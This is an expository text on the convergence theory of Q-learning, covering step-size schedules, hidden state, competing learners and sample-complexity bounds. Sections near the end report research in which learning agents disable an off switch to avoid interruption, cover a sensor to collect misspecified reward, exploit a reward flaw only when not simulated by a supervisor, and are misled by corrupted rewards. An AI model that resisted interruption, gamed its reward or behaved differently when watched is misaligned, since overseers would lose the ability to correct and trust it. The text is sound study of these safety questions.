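Ordinary exploration can produce such sparse visits. Suppose there is one state with two actions, one of which keeps looking worse. Under the fading exploration just described, the agent takes that action at time t with probability c/(2t). It does so infinitely often, but the expected sum of the step sizes at those visits is finite, c/2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.82c, so the entry's early value always keeps some influence. The exploration rule and the step-size rule each look reasonable, but together they violate the theorem's condition that the step sizes for each entry sum to infinity.

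Most early proofs avoid the problem by using a separate counter for each pair, so that the nth visit to a pair always gets the nth step size. Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, illustrate the difference with a state that the agent first reaches at time 100. With a counter, the first update to that state uses the first step size, whereas under a global schedule it uses the hundredth.

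In *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, Antrobius and Zhang (2026) regard the counters mainly as a technical convenience. They observe that most practitioners prefer a global schedule and that Sutton and Barto's textbook does not mention counters.

A global schedule of 1/t meets the conditions if every pair receives a fixed share of the visits. If the agent visits a pair on every fiftieth step, its step sizes are 1/50, 1/100, 1/150 and so on. Their sum is infinite but grows very slowly. After a million steps and 20,000 visits, the pair's starting value would still have about 81 per cent of the weight. If each pair had its own counter and used step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the starting value would have only 1/20,001 of the weight after the same number of visits.

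Proofs for global schedules usually need stronger assumptions about behaviour. The theorem Zhang checked in Lean requires a fixed behaviour policy that can reach every state-action pair from every other without being locked into a regular cycle. Its step sizes are 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1, so it does not cover 1/t-type schedules, although Zhang notes that a proof on paper does.

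*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) allows the behaviour policy to change with the table but requires the action probabilities to change smoothly with the entries. An epsilon-greedy agent does not meet this requirement, because its probabilities jump when one entry overtakes another.

For discounted problems, Antrobius and Zhang know of no method that converges with counters but diverges under a global schedule, given the usual assumptions about visits. A global schedule makes frequently visited entries change faster than others, but discounting keeps the process stable however much the speeds differ. They show that this stability can fail when the aim is to maximise the average reward per step. Their counterexample, a method for evaluating a fixed policy, always converges with counters but can diverge under a global schedule, depending on a setting that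 controls how fast the method updates its estimate of the average reward.

### Step sizes that never shrink

Many practitioners use a constant step size, such as 0.1. This satisfies the theorem's condition that the step sizes have an infinite sum, but violates the condition that their squares have a finite sum. The newest observation always has the same weight, so the noise never averages out.

The earlier example with two equally likely next states, worth 4 and 0, had noise of +1.8 or −1.8 in every target. If those two values stay fixed, the standard deviation of the entry in the long run is

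1.8 × √(α/(2 − α))

The size of the fluctuations is 1.04 for a step size of α = 0.5, 0.41 for α = 0.1 and 0.13 for α = 0.01. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the fluctuations to less than a third but makes learning about ten times slower.

Averaging the tables over a long run removes the fluctuations but generally leaves a bias. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, prove that with a small enough constant step size α, the probability distribution of the table converges exponentially fast. The mean of the limiting distribution generally differs from Q*. If each state has only one optimal action, the difference is αB plus smaller terms, where B depends on the MDP and the behaviour policy but not on α.

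Zhang and Xie tested this on a row of three cells and on a slippery four-by-four grid, with γ = 0.9 and constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. They averaged the second half of each run. The error fell quickly, then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the step size. With shrinking step sizes, the error fell much more slowly, especially on the grid.

The main part of the bias is proportional to α, so it can be cancelled. Zhang and Xie run Q-learning twice on the same data, with step sizes α and 2α, and subtract the second average from twice the first. The main part of the bias is 2αB in both quantities, so the subtraction removes it and leaves only the smaller terms.

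The bias can be larger when two actions tie for best. The estimates of both actions fluctuate by an amount of order √α, and the higher estimate is on average too high by a similar amount. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, prove that the bias can then be of order √α, in which case halving it requires dividing the step size by four. They also give a way of combining runs that removes the main part of the bias whether or not there are ties.

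Constant step sizes are still useful despite these results. An agent in a changing world needs to keep giving weight to new observations, and an approximate answer is often enough. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) proves that a constant step size, if small enough for the desired accuracy, achieves that accuracy with high probability after enough steps.

The condition on the squares is also stricter than necessary. Step sizes that shrink like 1/√t violate it, because their squares add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite limit, but Zhang points to newer work that can handle them using the differential-equation method.

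### Hidden state

The proofs use the Markov property to show that the noise in the updates has mean zero. If the agent cannot observe the full state, two different states can share one row of the table, and the entries in that row mix their values.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a two-state example of how much an agent can lose when it can't tell states apart. In state 1, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while B gives −1 and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, B gives 1 and leads to state 1, while A gives −1 and leaves the agent in state 2. The two states look the same to the agent. An agent that could tell them apart would alternate between A and B and earn 1 on every step, for a discounted return of 10 with γ = 0.9.

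An agent that always takes the same action gets at best one reward of 1, followed by −1 forever, which is worth −8. The loss is 18 points and grows in proportion to the size of the rewards. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect only a small loss of performance when a problem is only slightly non-Markovian.

Q-learning still converges in such a world if the behaviour policy is fixed and keeps trying every action, and if the step sizes never increase. (Strictly, the theorem of Singh and colleagues requires a tiny chance of an accidental move between the rooms.) The limit satisfies a Bellman equation with rewards and transitions averaged over the hidden states. Each state is weighted by the long-run share of time the agent spends there when it takes the given action, so the weights depend on how the agent behaves.

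Suppose the agent takes A with probability p, whatever has happened before. Frequent use of A tends to keep it in room 2, so it spends only a fraction 1 − p of its time in room 1. The average reward for A is then (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and for B it is 2p − 1. The equation gives the following limits:

| Probability of A during learning | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
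| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

An agent that mostly takes A therefore learns that B is better, and vice versa. With p = 0.8, the learned value of B converges to 6, but an agent that therefore always took B would get −8 at best. The behaviour policy here determines which action has the higher learned value in the limit, whereas in an MDP it affects only the speed of learning. An epsilon-greedy agent would undermine its own preferences, because once it takes B most of the time, A starts to look better.

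Later work shows when the limit is still useful. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove convergence for a wide class of environments when each pair has its own counter. Every pair must keep recurring, and the average reward and the frequencies of the next states after each pair must settle in the long run. The table then converges to the optimal values of an artificial MDP built from those averages.

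A policy that is optimal in the artificial MDP may not work well in the real world. Kara and Yüksel show that it can come close to optimal if the agent treats its last few observations and actions as the state and older information soon stops mattering. In the two-room example, remembering the last action is enough, because the agent is always in room 2 after A and in room 1 after B. A table with one row for each previous action therefore describes a proper MDP.

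The same theorem also applies to worlds with continuous states, such as the position of a robot. A table needs finitely many rows, so the designer has to divide the positions into cells. This hides the exact position within a cell and breaks the Markov property. The learned policy is still close to optimal if the cells are small enough and certain continuity conditions hold.

Majeed and Hutter identified a different favourable case in 2018. Q-learning can find the true optimal values if all histories that look the same to the agent have the same optimal action values, even if their next-state probabilities differ. In Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Q-learning reaches the correct values in simulated processes of this kind, including one with infinitely many underlying states that the agent perceives as only three. The two rooms do not meet this condition,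 because A is worth 10 in room 1 and 8 in room 2.

### A second learner

The transition probabilities of an MDP also have to stay the same over time. If two programs learn in the same world, each is part of the other's environment. Whenever one changes its policy, the other's rewards and transitions change too, and its older observations become outdated.

Economists have studied this with programs that set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues let two Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market, each choosing one of 15 prices every period. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 states and each program's table had 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95, the step size was constant, and each program chose a random price at time t with probability e^(−βt), where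 β was very small.

The researchers stopped a session when neither program's greedy policy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and more than 99.9 per cent of sessions met the first criterion.

The programs charged well above the competitive price. In this market, competition leads to a price of about 1.47, while two sellers acting as a monopoly would charge about 1.92. On average the programs gained 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, which corresponds to a price between about 1.70 and 1.80 if both charge the same steady price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for one period, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned punishment that sustains collusion.

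The convergence theorem can't be used to predict where these sessions end, because they don't meet its conditions. The rival's learning changes each program's environment, and the constant step size violates the condition on the squares. The exploration probabilities also add up to only about 1/β. With β = 0.000004, a value used in the experiments, each program makes about 250,000 random choices in total, however long it runs. By the time the stopping rule detects that the policies have stopped changing, the programs have nearly stopped testing alternatives. The policies may be stable because each is the best reply to the other, or because a program has too little recent experience of the alternatives. Calvano and colleagues compared the final policies with the best replies and found that many were optimal or close to it.

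Later critics disagreed about what the high prices mean. Abada and Lambin (2023) found similar results in a simulated market for electricity storage and attributed them to insufficient exploration rather than to sophisticated strategies. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined the pricing algorithm in detail and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices ended up much more competitive when the programs also used what they knew about demand to update the entries for prices they had not charged. Two learners in the same market can therefore settle on very different prices, depending on details that would not affect the limit for a single learner in an MDP.

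Kara and Yüksel's theorem applies to several learners if the averages that each one experiences converge. Each learner's policy is then optimal according to its own Q-table, which may rest on wrong assumptions about the other learners. Kara and Yüksel call this outcome a subjective equilibrium, and leave open whether one exists in general when all the learners keep learning.

### Rewards and discounting

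Bounded rewards are the easiest condition to relax, since Tsitsiklis's proof requires only finite variance. But some limit is necessary. If an action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected reward, which is therefore infinite, and the table has no correct value to approach. If a reward is bounded but measures the wrong thing, Q-learning still converges to the optimal values for that wrong reward.

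Discounting matters even in the smallest possible world, with one state, one action and a reward of 1 on every step. If γ = 1, the update becomes

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (1 + old Q) = old Q + α

The entry is the sum of all the step sizes so far, which grows without bound under the Robbins–Monro conditions. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, an entry that starts at 0 reaches only about 13.4 after a million visits. Each further visit adds less than a millionth, so on a graph the entry would look as if it had converged.

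If the reward is 0 instead, the entry stays at its starting value, because every number satisfies the Bellman equation when γ = 1.

### What can be checked during training

A programmer can check the conditions on the number of table entries, the discount factor and the step-size rule by reading the program before training starts. Clipping extreme rewards guarantees that rewards are bounded, but it may change which policy is optimal.

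Visits are harder to check, because the theorem requires infinitely many to each pair. One can use a log to count the agent's visits to each pair and add up the step sizes at those visits. This would expose the pair visited at times 2, 4, 8 and so on, which has only 19 visits after a million steps. But no finite log can show that visits will continue. That requires an argument about the behaviour policy and the world, for example that the agent takes every action with at least some fixed positive probability and can always return to every state. The workshop robot could not establish from its own experience that it can always return, because it has to jump before it can learn that there is no way back.

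Data can refute the Markov property but cannot confirm it. In the two-room example, we can sort the rewards for A by the previous action. The reward is always 1 after B and always −1 after A, so a few dozen steps would reveal that the past matters. If the reward depended in some unknown way on the last 20 actions, there would be more than a million sequences to compare. In a simulator, a programmer can read the code to see what the next state depends on. Outside a simulator, comparing early and late data can show whether the world has changed so far, but it can't predict later changes, such as a competitor switching to a new pricing program next month.

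## Why the proof does not depend on the data

None of the proofs described so far uses a particular set of observations. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a study for NASA by van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), gives the convergence of Q-learning as an example of a property that engineers can establish without concrete data, because the data in the proof are arbitrary.

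### Every world, almost every data stream

A data stream is the endless sequence of states, actions and rewards that an agent records. The theorem refers to data streams only after everything else is in place:

- for every finite MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1,
- for every behaviour policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair,
- for every starting table,
- on almost every data stream that this MDP and this policy can produce,

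the table converges to Q*, provided the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

The theorem Zhang checked in Lean is stated in the same order. It starts from any MDP and any fixed behaviour policy that meet its conditions, then constructs the probability distribution over the infinite paths they generate. The conclusion is that Q-learning converges on almost every path.

The order matters because the exceptional streams differ from world to world, and no stream leads to the correct values in every world. Suppose an action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and on one stream the long-run share of 1s is exactly 30 per cent. That stream is ordinary if the true probability of a 1 is 0.3, but exceptional if it is 0.5. Q-learning computes the same table from the stream in both worlds, and the table is correct only in the first.

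Someone who retrains an agent on new data can therefore rely on the old proof, as long as its conditions still hold. But a mistake in the proof would affect every agent that relies on it. Zhang mentions a peer-reviewed paper on a related method whose erratum shows that one of its main results was entirely wrong. He regards computer-checked proofs as the best protection against such mistakes.

### Evidence about one trained agent

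Van Wesel and Goodloe's example is an automatic gearbox controlled by Q-learning. The state consists of the vehicle's rounded speed, the engine speed in bands of 500 revolutions per minute, and the current gear. The controller can shift up, shift down or stay in gear, and it receives a large reward for reaching 30 metres per second quickly.

An engineer could test the trained gearbox on 1,000 simulated drives. If it reaches the target speed in 950 of them, that is evidence about this table under these driving conditions. After retraining, the engineer would have to run the test again.

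The same drives also give a statistical bound. If they are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is at least

0.95 − √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.911

The inequality holds for any success rate, so its proof, like the convergence proof, does not depend on the data. But the figure of 0.911 comes from the sample, and another thousand drives would give a different one.

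A third option is to verify the finished policy. One safety requirement is that the controller never shifts down in first gear. If speeds run from 0 to 30 metres per second in steps of 1, and engine speeds from 1,000 to 6,000 revolutions per minute in steps of 500, there are 31 × 11 = 341 states in first gear, and a program can look up the chosen action in each. This shows whether the policy meets the requirement even in states that no test drive reached. But if the gearbox continues to learn, the program must recheck every state whose preferred action might have changed.

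The convergence theorem applies to the gearbox before its first drive and would still apply with a different engine. The engineer can't use it to determine whether the present controller ever shifts down in first gear.

### What the data still have to provide

One can prove the theorem without data, but its conditions are requirements for the data stream. The stream must include infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and the rewards and next states must be fresh draws from fixed probabilities. Van Wesel and Goodloe note elsewhere in their study that convergence depends on the data an algorithm receives.

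A data stream can include every action infinitely often and still not sample outcomes with the correct probabilities. Suppose an action always ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, so its correct value is 0.5. An engineer records ten trials, seven of which happen to give a reward of 1, and trains the agent on this file repeatedly. The agent sees the action infinitely often and the step sizes can follow the usual rule, but the agent's estimate of the action's value converges to 0.7. "Arbitrary data" in the proof means any stream from a source that meets the conditions, and a file of ten repeated trials does not meet them.

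### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to resist

The theorem covers every behaviour policy that keeps visiting all state-action pairs, so an agent that acts at random and one that is nearly always greedy converge to the same table. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), used this to study whether people can repeatedly stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

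"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important and earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions change the task, because the robot often earns nothing when it goes out and so has more reason to stay in and sort boxes.

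Orseau and Armstrong solve this by making an interruption a temporary change of policy. When the operator gives a signal, the robot follows an interruption policy, such as one that drives it back inside. The rewards and transition probabilities stay the same, so Q* does too. The interruptions are then part of the behaviour policy, and Q-learning converges to Q* as long as the robot still visits every state-action pair infinitely often. If its own policy also becomes greedy in the limit, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong call such an agent safely interruptible.

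Sarsa lacks this property because it updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next, even if an operator forced that action. In the counterexample, γ is 0.5. In state 1, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while B gives 0.9 and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, A again gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take B, which gives 0.

Without interruptions, A is worth 2 in state 1 and B is worth 1.9, and Q-learning converges to these values. But suppose interruptions take effect at least half the time. Even if none came after the second step, A in state 1 would be worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Taking B forever is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a slightly modified Sarsa is safely interruptible. During an interruption, it updates towards an action drawn from its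 own policy instead of the forced one.

Their result needs the usual conditions of the convergence theorem, and every state must be reachable from every other. The operator's button must also fail sometimes, because an agent that is always interrupted in some state can never try its other actions there. In one scheme, the interruption takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n at the nth visit to a state, and the agent explores with probability 1/√n when left alone. With two actions, the chance that it freely tries a given one is at least

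1/√n × 1/√n × 1/2 = 1/(2n)

These chances add up to infinity, so exploration never ends. The button has a one in ten chance of failing at the 100th visit and a one in a hundred chance at the 10,000th. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the button could become reliable sooner.

The interruption must also change only which actions the agent takes. If a person picks up the robot and carries it inside, the same action leads to a different next state, and Q-learning will learn that going out in the rain has little value.

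In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the result to any rule that replaces the agent's chosen actions, provided the agent records the action actually carried out and still visits every state-action pair infinitely often. They tested this on two small grids. On one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it.

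On the other grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky, but Q-learning drank it, because it computes values as if the agent will always be able to carry out its choices. A designer can get the right behaviour on both grids by recording the agent's intended action in the whisky task, rather than the random one, so that the randomness is treated as part of the environment.

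The guarantee does not hold for several agents that learn separately. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that following closely lets it go faster, although Bob never interrupts it. Adam can then no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road.

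Adam's interruptions change how the front car behaves, and the front car is part of the environment Bob's car learns in. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that each agent can remove this bias by discarding observations affected by interruptions, if it can detect them. Agents that observe one another's actions and learn values for combinations of actions don't need to discard anything.

### No limit on the error at a given time

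The theorem does not restrict what the table contains at any particular step. If someone overwrites the whole table with arbitrary numbers after a million steps and lets the agent carry on, the new numbers are just another starting table. The remaining step sizes still add up to infinity and their squares still have a finite sum, so the table converges to Q* as before.

Two ordinary runs can also remain far apart for a long time. In a world with one state, one action, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the correct value is 10. A run that starts at 10 stays there. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a run that starts at 1,010 is still about 261 too high after a million visits, and one that starts ten times as far from 10 is still about 2,610 too high. All these runs satisfy the theorem, and none involves chance.

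### Learning the wrong reward

The proof holds for every MDP with bounded rewards, whether or not those rewards express what the designer wanted. Suppose a cleaning robot works in one room, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and can either clean or cover its dirt sensor. Cleaning should earn a reward of 1 and covering the sensor should earn 0, but covering it mistakenly earns 1.2.

| Action | Intended reward | Correct value for the intended reward | Recorded reward | Limit of Q-learning |
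|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11.8 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 | 9 | 1.2 | 12 |

In the limit, the greedy robot covers its sensor at every step and never cleans. All the conditions of the theorem hold, and the table is exactly right for the recorded rewards. More training only makes the preference for covering the sensor more certain.

The same thing happens if an attacker falsifies the rewards. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study an attacker who always reports the same false cost for the same state-action pair (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). They prove that Q-learning then converges with probability 1 to the optimal values for the false costs. The resulting error is at most

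(largest falsification) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, false rewards that are off by at most 0.01 can therefore shift the limit by at most 0.1.

Huang and Zhu use this bound to calculate how much falsification a policy can withstand. The intended values for the cleaning robot are 10 and 9, so an attacker has to move at least one of them by 0.5 to make covering the sensor look as good as cleaning. The bound guarantees that no falsification smaller than 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 can do this. The attacker would actually need 0.5 here, because both actions lead back to the same state and any effect on later rewards cancels out. The bound is lower because it also has to hold in worlds where one action leads to a long series of false rewards that the other avoids.

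The falsification need not be consistent, or even frequent. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, consider an attacker who can replace each reward with some small probability. In a version of their example, going left earns 1, going right earns −1, and what follows is worth the same either way. The attacker replaces one reward in a hundred, on average, with −299 for left and 299 for right. The average reward for going left becomes

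0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 299 = −2

and the average for going right becomes 2. Q-learning converges with probability 1 to a table in which right is better, although 99 per cent of the rewards were correct. By using larger false rewards, the attacker can make the error as large as they like. If the program clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, the averages would be 0.98 and −0.98, and left would remain the better action.

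Even without such clipping, a modified algorithm can limit the damage. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, replace each raw reward with an average of past rewards for the same state-action pair, calculated to limit the influence of extreme values. If a fraction ε of the rewards is corrupt, the error after T steps is of order 1/√T plus a remainder of order √ε, and they prove that no method can avoid a remainder of that order. Their defence requires most of the rewards to be genuine, so it would not help the cleaning robot, whose sensor gives the wrong reward every time it is covered.

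Interruptions would not correct the robot either. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen a correct reward function. If a person stopped the robot almost every time it tried to cover its sensor, the entries would still converge to 11.8 and 12, and the robot would keep trying.

Langlois and Everitt tested a similar case, in which an agent could exploit a flaw in its reward function. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy, and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. Q-learning learned to exploit the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept aborting the task and the agent earned little reward. An evolutionary algorithm, which searches directly for policies that earn a high total reward, learned to avoid the flaw in the simulation and exploit it in the real task. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable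 here, despite its lower reward, because it makes the faulty reward function obvious to the supervisor.

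## How long convergence takes

A step-size schedule can satisfy the convergence theorem and still be far too slow to use. This can happen even in a world with one state, one action and no randomness. Suppose the reward is always 0, so the correct value is 0, but the table's only entry starts at 1. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) uses an example of this kind with step sizes of 1/n, where n counts the visits, and proves that the number of visits needed to get close to the correct value can grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

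### One state, three schedules

The agent always returns to the same state, so its target is γ times the current entry, and each update multiplies the entry by a known factor:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × γ × old Q = (1 − (1−γ)α) × old Q

With γ = 0.9 and α = 1/n, the entry after N visits is

(1 − 0.1/1) × (1 − 0.1/2) × … × (1 − 0.1/N) ≈ 0.936/N^0.1

The error falls to 0.1 when N^0.1 reaches 9.36, which takes about 5 billion visits. Each further halving of the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many visits.

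Step sizes of 1/n^0.8 shrink more slowly than 1/n. The first N sum to about 5N^0.2 − 4.4, and the entry is close to e raised to minus one tenth of that sum. It falls to 0.1 after about 5,000 visits.

A third schedule takes the discount factor into account: α = 1/(1 + (1−γ)n). With γ = 0.9, the nth update multiplies the entry by (n + 9)/(n + 10), and most of the product cancels:

10/11 × 11/12 × … × (N + 9)/(N + 10) = 10/(N + 10)

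This equals 0.1 after exactly 90 visits. A longer horizon makes the contrast much greater:

| Step size at the nth visit | Visits to reach 0.1 with γ = 0.9 | Visits to reach 0.1 with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | about 5 billion | about 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1/n^0.8 | about 5,000 | about 230 million |
| 1/(1 + (1−γ)n) | 90 | 900 |

All three schedules meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, so the theorem gives the same guarantee for each of them.

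The first schedule is slow because it makes the entry a plain average of all its past targets. The early targets were computed from the entry itself when it was still badly wrong, and the first half of the targets always has half the weight. Under the third schedule with γ = 0.9, after many visits, the first half has about 0.1 per cent of the weight and the latest tenth has about 65 per cent.

Szepesvári, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1997), had already found the same slow rate in general MDPs. He assumed that a fixed probability distribution selects the pair to update at each step, and that each pair has its own counter and uses step sizes of 1/n. Let R be the probability of the rarest pair divided by that of the commonest. If R(1−γ) is below one half, the error after t steps is eventually at most of order

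1/t^(R(1−γ))

With γ = 0.9 and all state-action pairs equally likely, the bound shrinks as 1/t^0.1, the same rate as in the one-state example. If the rarest pair comes up a fifth as often as the most common one, the exponent is 0.02, and reducing the bound tenfold takes 10⁵⁰ times as many steps.

Szepesvári's proof compares Q-learning with an imaginary learner whose targets use the correct values of the next states. The imaginary learner only has to average out noise, and its error shrinks roughly like 1/√t. The real learner has to use its own estimates, which slows it down when γ is above one half. Szepesvári noted that estimating the transition probabilities and then planning with them avoids this delay.

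### How many samples are enough

A finite-time bound gives a number of observations, or samples, that is enough to reach a given accuracy. The simplest setting assumes a simulator that provides one fresh outcome for every state-action pair in each round, and the learner updates the whole table at once. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, and ε is the largest error allowed in any table entry.

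For step sizes of 1/n^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, Even-Dar and Mansour's upper bound on the number of samples is, apart from constants and logarithms,

|S||A| × [ (1/((1−γ)⁴ε²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1−γ))^(1/(1−ω)) ]

The first term covers the time needed to average out the noise, and the second covers the time needed for the starting values to fade. Raising ω reduces the first term and increases the second. At ω = 0.8 both grow with the fifth power of the effective horizon, since 4/0.8 and 1/0.2 are both 5. At ω = 0.9 the second term grows with the tenth power. For step sizes of 1/n, the upper bound is exponential, and the one-state example shows that it has to be.

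Later proofs for the third schedule, and for suitably small constant step sizes, gave a bound of |S||A|/((1−γ)⁵ε²). A rough calculation explains the fifth power. Values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so the noise in a single target can have variance of order 1/(1−γ)². After t rounds, an entry is in effect an average of its latest (1−γ)t targets, which reduces the variance to 1/((1−γ)³t). Errors then spread between entries and can grow by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which multiplies the variance by 1/(1−γ)². Setting this variance equal to ε² gives t = 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²).

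Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, removed one of these factors. Earlier proofs had assumed the worst possible error at every update. Li and colleagues followed the errors through many updates at once, which gave a smaller total, and proved that plain Q-learning needs at most about

|S||A| / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples. The best possible method needs a number that grows with the third power of the effective horizon. For an MDP with 1,000 state-action pairs and an allowed error of 0.1, the formulas give the following numbers, again without constants and logarithms:

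| Bound | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and Mansour, step sizes 1/n^0.8 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Later proofs with the fifth power | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Li and colleagues | 10⁹ | 10¹³ |
| Best possible method | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |

Halving the allowed error quadruples every number except those in the first row, which grow by a factor of about 5.7.

The omitted factors are large. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, the number of rounds T must be at least

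c × (log T)⁴ × log(|S||A|T/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and c is a constant whose value they do not give. For γ = 0.9, the short formula gives a million rounds of 1,000 samples each. With natural logarithms, δ = 0.01 and c = 1, the full formula gives about 40 trillion rounds. The short formula is useful for comparing problems, for example to see that a horizon ten times as long may need 10,000 times as many samples. Neither formula is much use for setting a training budget.

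The final version of the paper also proves that plain Q-learning cannot avoid the fourth power. Li and colleagues constructed an MDP with four states in which the algorithm needs at least 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. One of the states has two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and usually leaves the agent where it is, but occasionally sends it to a state with no further rewards. With γ = 0.9, the agent stays with probability 0.963 and both actions are worth 7.5. The update uses the higher of the two estimates, which tends to be too high.

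Another state has the same reward and transition probabilities as the state with two actions, but only one action. Li and colleagues use it to cover step sizes that are too large to average out the noise or too small to make progress. For step sizes in between, the state with two actions causes the delay. Their proof covers constant step sizes and schedules of the form 1/(1 + c(1−γ)n), with all Q-table entries starting at 0, so other schedules might do better.

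If every state has only one action, so that there is no maximum to take, the third power is enough for plain Q-learning. With two or more actions, methods that estimate the transition probabilities reach the third power, and so does a version of Q-learning with an extra step to reduce the noise.

### Why the maximum is too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. The maximum is therefore too high on average, even though each estimate is correct on average. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998.

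Q-learning uses this maximum in its targets, so the error spreads to other entries. The effect can be large, as van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* (2010) with a simulated game of roulette. The player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of $0. A bet returns the player to the same state, and the discount factor is 0.95. Walking away is optimal and worth $0, so a typical bet is worth −$0.053.

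In each trial, van Hasselt updated the entries for all 171 actions. After 100,000 trials with step sizes of 1/n, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. With step sizes of 1/n^0.8, they were between $9.58 and $9.64. He chose the second schedule because Even-Dar and Mansour had found such schedules better in theory and in practice.

The values are so close together because all the bets lead back to the same state. If one bet has been lucky, its high estimate enters the targets of all the others. The 1/n schedule makes this error shrink slowly. With γ = 0.95, an error present after 1,000 trials would still have 79 per cent of its size after 100,000, even if the maximum introduced no further error. The values will eventually converge to the correct ones, since the conditions of the theorem hold, but a player who followed the estimates after 100,000 trials would keep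 betting.

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables, A and B, and updates one of them at random at each step. To update A, the agent finds the best next action according to A but takes its value from B. Suppose the two next actions have values of 4 and 3 in A, and 2 and 3.5 in B. The agent picks the first action and uses the value 2. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 2.8, whereas ordinary Q-learning with table A would use 4.6.

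The two tables learn from different samples, so noise that makes an action look best in A does not also raise its value in B. For the two actions worth 0, the value read from the second table correctly averages 0. But the method can underestimate. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, with the same noise of plus or minus 1. The highest estimate averages 1.25, while the double estimate averages 0.75 because the first table sometimes picks the worse action.

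Van Hasselt proved that both tables in double Q-learning converge to Q* with probability 1 under conditions close to those for ordinary Q-learning. Each target for table A is the ordinary target plus γ times the difference between the two tables' values for the chosen action. On average, the updates shrink this difference, so it tends to 0 and the usual contraction argument applies.

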